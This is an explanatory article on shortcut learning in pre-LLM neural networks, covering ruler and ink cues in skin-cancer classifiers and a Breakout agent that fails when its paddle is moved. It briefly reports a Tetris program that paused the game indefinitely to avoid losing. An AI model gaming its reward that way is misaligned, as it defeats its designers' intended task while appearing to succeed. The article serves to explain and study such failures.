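# Shortcut learning in neural networks before large language models: the skin-cancer ruler, the Breakout paddle and the limits of benchmark success

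## What a benchmark score measures and what a shortcut is

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data drawn the same way, but fails when conditions change in ways that leave the task the same. Image classifiers, language classifiers and game-playing agents have all learned such rules. One skin-lesion classifier treated rulers in the photographs as signs of cancer. One agent that played the Atari game Breakout failed after researchers moved its paddle by a few pixels. Systems like these often score well on the usual tests before anyone notices a problem.

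### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a malignant lesion. In supervised training, people supply examples labelled with the right answers. The parameters start at random values. The network processes some of the examples, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. An example's loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and becomes large as it approaches 0.

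Most optimisers are some form of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Each training step moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times. The loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so the network can lower it by using any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the labels, whether or not a doctor would accept that pattern as evidence.

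The convolutional network was the standard design for images in the 2010s. Its first layer slides small filters, perhaps five pixels by five, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Because each filter passes over every position, the network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. A fully connected network, the older and simpler design, has a separate weight for every pixel, so nothing in its design makes it respond to a pattern the same way in different positions.

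In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. It receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. In an Atari game, the observation is a few recent screen frames, the action is a joystick move and the reward usually comes from the score. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from an observation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards. The agent also produces its own training data, since its moves determine which frames come next. If it plays only one version of a game, its training data contains no frames from other versions.

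### What the test score estimates

A network could reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so engineers keep some examples out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces benchmarking to one trick, splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Model builders may do anything they like with the training set, and models are ranked by their scores on the test set. A benchmark is a public contest of this kind, with a fixed dataset and scoring method.

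Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the score as a measurement and ask what it measures. For a model f, a test set of n examples and an error measure ℓ, the score is the empirical error:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

People want it as an estimate of the expected error, the average over everything that the same way of collecting data could have produced. If P is the distribution of that data, the expected error is

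$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The estimate is sound if the test data had no influence on the model, the examples are independent draws from the one distribution P, and there are enough of them. A same-distribution test (in the literature, an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed") is designed to meet these conditions by using held-out examples collected in the same way as the training examples. It supports conclusions about new examples from P. A claim about image classification in general, or about diagnosing cancer, also requires that the dataset represent the task and that the model still perform well when someone poses the same task in another way. Freiesleben and Zezulka group these further assumptions under construct validity, a term from psychology.

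The gap matters because very different rules can have the same expected error. Take two predictors, f and g, and a second distribution Q, in which the task is the same but the data come from somewhere else. Nothing prevents

$$R_P(f) = R_P(g) \quad \text{while} \quad R_Q(f) \neq R_Q(g)$$

Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show a cow, and that grass appears in 90% of the cow pictures and 10% of the others. Predictor g answers "cow" whenever there is grass. Predictor f uses the animal's shape and is wrong 10% of the time. Both are right 90% of the time under P. In a collection where grass appears in half of the cow pictures and half of the others, f still scores 90%, if the animals are no harder to see, but g falls to 50%. If grass appears in only 10% of the cow pictures and 90% of the others, g scores 10%.

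A larger test set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the expected error under P, which is the same for f and g. Someone could still tell these two predictors apart by looking at their individual mistakes, which fall on different pictures. But if grass and cows always went together in P, and f made no errors, f and g would give the same answer on every example that P can produce. No test drawn from P, of any size and with any error measure, could then tell them apart. Only a shifted test could, meaning one whose examples are collected or altered differently from the training examples (an out-of-distribution or o.o.d. test in the literature).

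### Four nested classes of rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) builds a taxonomy of rules on this point and illustrates it with a toy problem, telling a star from a moon. The 4,000 training images, half with a star and half with a moon, were 200 by 200 pixels. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons in the other two. The moons were also smaller. Each class of rule in the taxonomy is a subset of the one before it, and the table shows how well the rules excluded at each stage perform.

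| Kind of rule | Training data | Same-distribution test | Shifted tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | "star" if any pixel is white |
| Overfitting solution | passes | fails | fails | a list of the training images with their labels |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails at least one | go by location, or count white pixels |
| Intended rule | passes | passes | passes | go by shape |

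A three-layer fully connected network reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues then tested it on 2,000 images in which the shapes could lie anywhere, and it scored 51.0%. A network that used only location would score about the same, because half of the shapes now fall in the quarters where that rule gives the wrong answer. A convolutional network scored 100% on both sets. Geirhos and colleagues explain that its design rules out the location shortcut.

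The convolutional network did not necessarily use shape. The second set of images moved the stars and moons without resizing them, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%. A shifted test can rule out reliance only on the cues it varies, and randomising the sizes would expose the pixel counter. The last row of the table is less certain than the others for the same reason. The intended rule has to pass all *relevant* shifted tests, and somebody must decide which changes are relevant, that is, which ones leave the task unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues therefore want a good shifted test to have a well-defined intended solution. A test on white noise would shift the distribution for a network trained on photographs, but the images would have no correct label.

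The network that failed on the moved shapes had still generalised in a sense, because its rule applied to images it had never seen. It would presumably have applied the same rule to any other object in the top right corner. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as failures to generalise in the intended direction, and they point out that ordinary image classifiers will label abstract patterns as guitars with high confidence.

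### Shortcuts and overfitting

Shortcuts and overfitting produce different test results, although people sometimes describe a shortcut as a kind of overfitting. A network overfits when it fits accidents of its particular training examples, such as the noise in individual images. Those accidents do not recur in held-out examples, so the error is low in training and clearly higher on a test set from the same distribution. An ordinary benchmark therefore reveals overfitting, and training on more examples of the same kind usually reduces it.

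A shortcut relies on a surface cue, an input detail that goes with the answer in a dataset but isn't what the task is about. The link between cue and label is called a spurious correlation because it holds in this dataset but may not hold elsewhere. A random split puts the link in both the training and test sets, so the training and test errors are similar and the benchmark score doesn't reveal the shortcut. Collecting more data in the same way reproduces the link. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcut opportunities remain even though datasets have grown by orders of magnitude.

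Benchmark scores can also mislead when researchers reuse the test data. For years researchers chose their designs by results on the same test images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. This breaks the condition that the test data have no influence on the model. In a 2019 study discussed by Freiesleben and Zezulka, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried to find out how much this had distorted the scores. They collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same, and the drop was smaller for the newer and more accurate models. If tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, the newer models should have been affected at least as much, so the team attributed it to subtle differences between the two test sets.

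The new pictures may have been harder, so that drop doesn't prove that the models relied on shortcuts. It does show how narrow P is, because people who tried to sample from it again ended up with a slightly different distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores don't indicate error rates on image classification in general. They consider the rankings much more trustworthy, because models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image tasks too.

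### Whose intention

The "intended" solution is the one the designers want, and the loss function does not specify which one that is. In the star and moon images, location predicts the labels exactly as well as shape does. Geirhos and colleagues say that a network cannot infer the difference from the training data, and that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". If they had wanted a position detector, the fully connected network would have learned the intended rule and the convolutional network an unintended one, even with the same images, labels and loss.

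Designers cannot easily fix this by writing the purpose down, because nobody can formally state the intended rule for a complex problem. That is why engineers use learning from examples. The examples then have to convey the purpose, and they do so only where the rival cues lead to different answers.

In reinforcement learning, the reward replaces the loss and has the same limitation. Geirhos and colleagues mention a Tetris program that paused the game so that it would never lose, and they count this as a shortcut. The fault differs somewhat from the one in Breakout, where the agent played well until somebody changed the screen. The Tetris program failed at the intended task even under its training conditions, because the measure of success was wrong.

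Researchers have not agreed on how to define shortcuts without relying on human judgement, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition. One candidate, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but after deployment it carries none. This definition works for data in which the core feature (the property that the intended rule uses) leaves some doubt about the label and a surface cue reduces that doubt. It does not work for the stars and moons, where shape fully determines the label. Location adds no information there, so it would not count as spurious, even though the fully connected network relied on it.

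For agents, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) offers a more practical criterion, which it applies to robot policies that follow verbal instructions. If task A always came with visual cue A in training, and task B with cue B, the test pairs each task with the other's cue. It then counts how often the robot attempts the task that went with the cue in training instead of the one it was told to do. This count is more informative than a failure rate, since a robot can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as dropping an object.

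### Rats and a horse

Experimental psychologists encountered this problem long before it appeared in neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to learn their way through a maze by telling apart similar colours, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats no longer succeeded. The story rests on a personal communication from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

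In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed that the horse could reason. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes tests in which the questioner sometimes did not know the answer. When Hans had to tap out numbers shown on cards, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 if nobody present knew it. For addition, two people each whispered one number into his ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that tiredness could not explain the failures.

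The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. People bent forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. An ordinary performance, with a questioner who knew the answer, was like a same-distribution test, and Hans could keep passing it indefinitely.

Removing the visual cue was difficult. With large blinders, Hans got 6% of answers right when the questioner was certainly out of sight and 89% when the questioner was in view. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which brings the success rate "without sight" to about 53% and made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal.

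## How rulers became a sign of skin cancer

Dermatologists tend to measure a skin lesion only when it worries them. They photograph it beside a small ruler and often take a biopsy, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines under a microscope. The photograph later enters a collection of images, labeled with the pathologist's diagnosis. Since dermatologists' worries are right more often than chance, rulers appear in a larger share of the malignant pictures than of the benign ones. A network trained on the collection can lower its loss by responding to the rulers.

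The best-known case involves a network from Stanford University, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. The controlled experiments on rulers and ink came later and used a different network.

### The Stanford network and its data

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) used 129,450 images of 2,032 skin diseases from 18 online collections and Stanford's hospital. The team started with Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google already trained on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on the skin images, using 757 disease classes as labels. They added up the probabilities of the malignant classes to get a probability of malignancy. A ruler could help the network by making the malignant classes more probable, even though "malignant" was not itself a training label.

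The tests used 1,942 other images, all with biopsy results. At least 21 dermatologists viewed samples of 111 to 135 of these and said whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. The team compared sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions called malignant) with specificity (the share of benign lesions called benign). The network returns a probability, so both values depend on the cut-off for calling a lesion malignant. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against specificity at every cut-off gives a curve, and the usual summary is the area under it, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three comparisons, and most dermatologists'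 results fell below its curve.

The team kept all photographs of the same lesion on one side of the split between training and validation. This guards against memorising lesions, but not against learning from a habit that many clinics share, such as placing a ruler beside a suspicious lesion. The random rotations, crops and flips used in training don't break the link between rulers and cancer either, since a ruler is still recognisable when rotated or flipped.

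The Stanford data combined collections that contained only biopsied lesions with online collections that dermatologists had labelled, not necessarily after a biopsy. In the online collections, the link between rulers and cancer labels could be even closer, because the same opinion may have determined both whether a lesion was measured and how it was labelled. The link may be weaker where every lesion was biopsied, because doctors seldom cut out a mole that doesn't concern them. Many of the benign lesions in those collections had therefore worried somebody too, and may also have a ruler beside them.

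### What the Stanford group reported

The main text of the 2017 paper does not mention rulers. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and one of its authors, described the problem that year to The Daily Beast. He said that in the team's images, dermatologists had tended to measure only the lesions that concerned them, and the algorithm was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Novoa gave the same account a year later in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, as a small example of the biases a dataset can pass on. Both interviews are about the 2017 paper's network and data, not a later model.

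The journal article usually cited for the story is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to two letters about the promise and pitfalls of such classifiers. Three of its five authors had also worked on the 2017 paper. Its abstract discusses whether the classifiers will generalise across diagnostic settings, but does not mention rulers or give any figures.

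Novoa's remarks are best read as a report of something the team noticed, since they contain no measurements. He did not say how many of the malignant and benign images contained rulers, or describe a comparison of the same lesion with and without a ruler.

That matters because a network that ignored rulers could have given the team the same impression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the images show malignant lesions, and that rulers appear in 60% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones. Then 86% of the images with a ruler are malignant, compared with 31% of those without. A perfect classifier that used only the lesion would match these percentages, so anyone who looked through its answers would see that it called lesions malignant far more often when a ruler was present.

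Testing whether the ruler itself changes the network's answer requires a counterfactual edit, which changes one element of an input and leaves everything else alone. Here, that means giving the network the same image of a lesion with and without the ruler. Novoa's explanation is plausible, and experiments on other networks support the mechanism, but his remarks do not establish that the Stanford network worked this way.

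### How much a ruler changes the odds

The same invented numbers show how far a ruler ought to change the diagnosis within that collection. The odds of malignancy are the probability that a lesion is malignant divided by the probability that it is benign. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(M \mid a, r)}{P(B \mid a, r)} = \frac{P(M \mid a)}{P(B \mid a)} \times \frac{P(r \mid M)}{P(r \mid B)}$$

Here M means malignant, B means benign, a is the appearance of the lesion and r is the presence of a ruler. The formula assumes that, within each diagnosis, rulers appear equally often regardless of how the lesion looks. The last factor is 0.6/0.1 = 6.

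If a lesion's appearance makes it 20% likely to be malignant, its odds of malignancy are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A ruler in the image multiplies those odds by 6 to give 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Since 40% of the malignant images and 90% of the benign ones lack a ruler, its absence multiplies the original odds by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, which lowers the probability from 20% to 10%.

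Both answers are right for that collection. Of the lesions that look like this one and have a ruler beside them, 60% are malignant. Cross-entropy loss is lowest on average when the network gives that figure, and a test on images from the same distribution would confirm it.

In a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, the ruler no longer helps predict the diagnosis. If nothing else has changed, the lesion is 20% likely to be malignant, but the network still outputs 60%. If its cut-off is 50%, the network flags any lesion whose appearance alone justifies a probability above about 14%. It therefore flags all of 100 lesions that each look 20% likely to be malignant, although about 80 of them are benign.

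The opposite error, missing a cancer because the photo has no ruler, could be more dangerous. Dermatology Times raised the prospect of an app that would let people photograph their own skin, and few of them would add a ruler. If a lesion's appearance makes it 60% likely to be malignant, the odds are 1.5. The missing ruler lowers the odds to 0.67, a probability of 40%, so the app raises no alarm.

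The formula's assumption is not quite true. Dermatologists decide what to measure largely by looking, so the presence of a ruler partly duplicates information in the lesion's appearance. A network that read lesions as well as the dermatologist did would therefore gain less from the ruler than a factor of 6. Its remaining gain would come from what the dermatologist knew that the picture doesn't show, such as how fast the lesion had grown. To that extent, a network that relies on rulers is picking up the examiner's opinion, much as Clever Hans did.

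### Scale bars and ink on the same lesions

Researchers at Heidelberg University later ran the missing kind of test on a different network, Moleanalyzer-Pro, which is made by the German company FotoFinder and approved as a medical device in Europe. It classifies dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues used pictures of 107 ordinary moles and 23 melanomas. They made six more versions of each picture by digitally adding scale bars of different designs from different manufacturers, for a total of 910 images.

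Without a scale bar in the image, the network correctly classified 94 of the 107 benign moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bar designs reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

The Heidelberg group had already tested ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas) before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, the ink in surgical markers. They then cropped all the marked pictures by hand to leave mainly the lesion.

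| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scale bar | 87.0% | 87.9% | 13 of 107 | 0.953 |
| The four harmful scale bars | 87.0–95.7% | 0–43.9% | 60 to 107 of 107 | as low as 0.520 |
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The sensitivities are rough estimates, because each of the 23 melanomas accounts for more than four percentage points. The drop in specificity is too large to be sampling error. The researchers added the bars digitally, so nothing else in those pictures changed.

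The ink experiment needed new photographs, and a new photograph can change the score even if the skin hasn't changed. For *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2026 poster, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues photographed 385 lesions repeatedly, sometimes changing the zoom or rotating the camera, and the network's verdict changed with a probability of 7.5%. Ink added 41 false alarms among 107 moles, a net change of 38%, which is more than retaking the pictures could plausibly explain.

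The cropped pictures produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the clean pictures, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have cut away other misleading surroundings or helped by making the lesion fill more of the frame. The improvement therefore cannot be used to measure how much harm the ink does.

How much harm lower specificity does in a clinic depends on how rare melanoma is. The meta-analysis *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that melanomas typically make up 2 to 5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess, but 30 to 50% of most test sets for such networks. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, 30 of them melanomas, and the rates from the ink experiment apply. Ink on every lesion would increase the network's false alarms from about 154 to about 526, and the network would find perhaps one more melanoma.

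The AUC gives some idea of how the added objects changed the scores. In the odds example, a ruler in every picture multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The order of the lesions stays the same, so the AUC does too, and the clinic could correct for the ruler by raising the cut-off from 50% to 86%. Ink had roughly this effect, since specificity fell steeply while the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. With the worst scale bars, the AUC was 0.520, which is barely better than guessing, and changing the cut-off cannot fix that. With at least one design, the network classified all 107 moles as melanomas and still missed at least one of the 23 real melanomas.

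### A learned link or an unfamiliar object

These experiments show that the network's answers depend on ink and on some scale bars, but not how that dependence arose. The Heidelberg group suggested that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. Ink would then be the same kind of shortcut as the ruler in Novoa's account. Alternatively, the training images may have included too few such objects for the network to learn to ignore them. The network may also have mistaken the ink for part of a lesion. Dermatologists consider blue-white areas in a lesion a sign of melanoma, and violet ink on skin could look similar to a network.

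Anyone with the training images could learn a good deal by counting how often ink and scale bars appear with each diagnosis. Outsiders cannot do this because both the network and its training data are proprietary (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, *Skin Deep Unlearning*, 2022).

The indirect evidence is mixed. Ink moved the scores towards melanoma, as we would expect if the network had learned to associate ink with melanoma, but not if the ink were merely unfamiliar. However, two of the six scale bars did not significantly reduce specificity, and a network that had learned to treat scale bars in general as a sign of cancer should have reacted to all six. Perhaps the training set contained melanomas with some manufacturers' bars and not others, or perhaps some of the designs resemble structures inside a lesion.

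In another Heidelberg experiment on the same product, *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network* (2021), Sies, Winkler and colleagues took images of 233 lesions and added the dark rim that a dermatoscope can leave around a picture. Small and medium rims made little difference. Large rims raised the scores and lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, while the AUC hardly changed, from 0.961 to 0.962. Dark corners are common in dermoscopic images, so the network had probably met the smaller ones in training. Since only large rims did harm, the network seems to have been reacting to something unusual, although a training set in which large rims went with melanoma could have the same effect.

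A useful control would be an object unrelated to medicine, such as a strip of coloured tape. If tape raised the scores as much as ink does, there would be less reason to think the network had learned to link ink with cancer. Until someone runs such a test or inspects the training data, the Heidelberg results are strong evidence that the network relies on surface cues, but they are weaker evidence of why it does so.

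Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested the learned link directly by controlling the training data. Using 35,574 public images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), they deliberately tied ink to cancer by removing benign training images that had ink and adding 20 randomly altered copies of each melanoma image that had it. In a separate version of the data, they did much the same with rulers, using 18 copies. They then tested the trained networks on the Heidelberg lesions with and without ink. For the ruler test, they superimposed rulers on the plain pictures.

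The network trained on the ruler-skewed data had an AUC of 0.999 on the plain pictures and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers. For ink, the AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.902. A link between object and diagnosis in the training data is therefore enough to produce this sort of failure. But Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had chosen the amount of skew to match the Heidelberg results, so we can't infer from the experiment how strong the effect would be in the images clinics actually collect, or what happened during Moleanalyzer-Pro's training.

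### What the rest of the picture gives away

Rulers are one of several cues around a lesion. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) name two others that recur in dermoscopic datasets. One is the tone of the surrounding skin, if doctors photographed one diagnosis more often on lighter skin. The other is the shape of the dark corners, which differs between instruments and so can identify the clinic, much as markers on chest X-rays can identify the hospital. Their method locates the lesion using maps of the pixels that contributed most to a classifier's answer, but they first have to suppress the rulers, which would otherwise dominate the maps.

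In 2019 Bissoto and colleagues tested how much the surroundings of a lesion can predict alone. They erased the lesions from the images and trained a classifier on what was left. According to Attia and Mukherjee, this classifier still beat a benchmark calibrated on dermatologists.

The experiment shows that the images contain enough information outside the lesion to support a good score, but a classifier trained on whole images might still rely mostly on the lesion. Erasing a lesion can also leave clues, because the size or outline of the blank patch can reveal something about what was there unless the patch is the same in every picture. The skin around a lesion can hold real evidence, such as sun damage, so a network that uses it is not always taking a shortcut. Even so, a high score on such a dataset is poor evidence that a network has learned to assess lesions.

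### Training a network to ignore rulers

Both Heidelberg papers on added objects advise doctors to keep such objects out of pictures intended for a network. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei think it highly unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits. Cropping the pictures requires an experienced dermatologist, to avoid losing important parts. The two researchers instead tried to make the network "unlearn" the objects.

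The networks had three parts. The first turned the image into a list of numbers, called features. The second used these features to diagnose the lesion, and the third used them to predict whether the image contained a ruler. Training adjusted the third part to make its predictions more accurate, while adjusting the first part to produce features that made them less accurate. If this works perfectly, the features carry no information about the ruler, so the diagnosis cannot depend on it.

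They compared two published versions of this idea and a hybrid, training each network six times from different random starting points. The hybrid did best on the ruler pictures, raising the AUC from 0.831 to 0.958 and recovering about three quarters of the loss. Its AUC on the plain pictures stayed at 0.999. Another version did best on ink, raising the AUC from 0.902 to 0.957 and recovering a little under two thirds of the loss.

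The method protects only against cues that people have identified in advance, and someone has to label every training image for those cues. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei labelled the rulers entirely by hand, which an untrained person can do quickly.

Bissoto's group had less success in an earlier attempt, in 2020, when it tried to remove seven such cues at once with one of the same techniques. It concluded that the technique was not ready for the task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the group did not test the seven corrections separately, so one of them may have spoiled the others. Their own results partly support this objection, since no single technique was best for both rulers and ink. But they worked with one artificially strengthened cue at a time, which is easier than handling the many weaker cues in a real collection.

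### The same product in recent clinical tests

Moleanalyzer-Pro has since done well in one setting and badly in another. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested it at two skin-cancer clinics in Queensland, Australia. Between 2021 and 2024, experienced doctors photographed and then biopsied 373 lesions they suspected were melanoma. They did not see the network's score during the consultation. The network flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and cleared 139 of the other 259 lesions, a specificity of 53.7%. The AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other.

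The product classified 56.6% of the lesions correctly. Calling every lesion harmless would have been correct for 69% but would have missed every melanoma. American and European studies of the same product had found sensitivities of 81.6 to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8 to 88.9%.

On the baseline images in the 2026 Heidelberg study, the network's results were close to the earlier ones, with a sensitivity of 91.9%, a specificity of 87.8% and an AUC of 0.947. Zimmermann and colleagues considered the network highly robust to ordinary variation between pictures. Even so, its classification had a 7.5% chance of changing on a repeat image, or about one in 13, and they recommend using the network to support doctors' decisions rather than replace them.

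Much of the gap between Queensland and Heidelberg may come from the choice of lesions. The Queensland set contained only lesions that had already worried an experienced doctor, so it had no obviously harmless moles. Its 114 melanomas were also at an early stage. In 85 of them the cancer had not grown beyond the outermost layer of the skin, and none of the rest was more than a millimetre thick. In Heidelberg, 206 of the 385 lesions were of a kind that is easier to identify as benign. Experts had agreed on the diagnosis without needing a biopsy, and at least a year of follow-up supported their judgement.

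Neither study isolates the effect of rulers. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the zoom, rotation and repetition of the picture, and the Queensland team compared the network's scores with biopsy results without altering the images. Differences in equipment, skin or local photography habits could have contributed to the poor Australian results, as could surface cues. Adding and removing scale bars in images of the same 373 lesions would show how much of the error, if any, comes from the bars.

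## Why moving the paddle defeats a Breakout agent

Researchers have more control with video games than with a proprietary skin-lesion classifier. They know what an agent could have seen during training, and they can rebuild the game with one detail changed.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Breaking bricks earns points, and the player loses one of five lives whenever the ball gets past the paddle. In the common research setup that *IxDRL* (2023) describes, the agent has four actions: move left, move right, fire (which launches the ball) and do nothing. It receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. It needs more than one frame to tell which way the ball is moving.

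### From frames to actions

The agent in the paddle experiment learned by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Many copies of the agent, 16 in their main experiments, play separate copies of the game at once and update one shared network. The network outputs a policy π (the "actor"), which gives a probability for each action, and an estimate V(s) (the "critic") of the total reward still to come from situation s, with later rewards counting for less.

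After every five actions, or sooner if the game ends, the program calculates how much better things went than the critic had estimated. This difference is called the advantage:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r is the reward at each step, k is at most 5, and γ is 0.99. In its simplest form, the update to the policy is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

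An action with a positive advantage becomes more probable in that situation, and an action with a negative advantage becomes less probable.

The critic matters in Breakout because returning the ball earns no points until the ball reaches a brick, which may happen after the five actions are over. Neither formula refers to a ball or a paddle, but with training the critic gives higher values to screens where the ball is on its way up than to screens where it is slipping past the paddle. Returning the ball then has a positive advantage immediately.

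After four days of training, A3C scored 681.9 points at the Atari game Breakout, and a version with a built-in memory scored 766.8. DQN, an earlier Atari agent also from Google DeepMind, had scored 303.9.

For their first set of Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues used a small network. Its first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move across the screen four pixels at a time and each produce a 20 by 20 grid of responses. The second layer has 32 filters, which move across those grids two cells at a time and each produce a 9 by 9 grid, for a total of 32 × 81 = 2,592 numbers. A fully connected layer links all of these numbers to each of its 256 units, which the network uses to calculate its two outputs.

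The fully connected layer has 2,592 × 256 = 663,552 weights, about 98% of the network's total. Each weight applies to one filter's output at one place on the screen, so what this layer learns about one position does not carry over to another.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

In ordinary Breakout the paddle is always at the same height. One policy could find the paddle, predict where the ball will reach that height, and move the paddle there. Another could react to specific pixel patterns in specific places, without any general way of finding a paddle. If both choose the same action on every screen the game can produce, they earn the same reward, and training has no more reason to favour the first than it had to favour shape over location in the stars and moons example.

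*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of game state. On-policy states are those an agent meets when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are ones it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states make sense under the rules of the game, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the usual start. A raised paddle is unreachable because the joystick only moves the paddle sideways, so the agent would never see one in the standard game, even if it played for longer or more adventurously.

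The fully connected layer makes the second kind of policy easy to learn. If the paddle appears in the bottom row of the 9 by 9 grid, training adjusts the weights for that row to respond to it. The row above has separate weights, and during training that part of the screen contained only the ball or empty space. If the paddle moves up a row, its signal passes through weights that training did not adjust for a paddle.

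Aiming for the wrong height would probably cause few misses by itself. If a ball falls at 45 degrees towards a paddle three pixels higher than usual, it reaches the paddle's level three pixels short of where it would normally land. A player who could see the paddle but kept aiming for the old height would be three pixels off, and most of the misses would be balls that were going to land near the paddle's edge. An agent that collapses after such a small change has more likely lost track of the paddle.

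Each row of the grid corresponds to a step of eight pixels, so a shift of a few pixels may not move the paddle into another row, but it can still change the responses considerably. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the problem to strides, the steps that filters take across an image. For example, if a filter responds only when a shape is exactly at its centre, and it stops at every second pixel, it detects the shape at even positions and misses it at odd ones. A shift is guaranteed to preserve the pattern of responses only if it is a multiple of the product of all the strides. In the A3C network that product is eight, so an exact match is guaranteed only when the vertical shift is a multiple of eight pixels.

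Azulay and Weiss measured the effect in image classifiers by moving or resizing 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel. In the worst cases, the network's top prediction changed about 30% of the time. Training on randomly placed crops should have taught these networks to ignore such shifts, but they learned to do so mainly for pictures that resembled the training set, where photographers tend to put a dog's face in the middle of the frame. The chance of a changed prediction ranged from close to zero for the most typical pictures to nearly 30% for the least typical.

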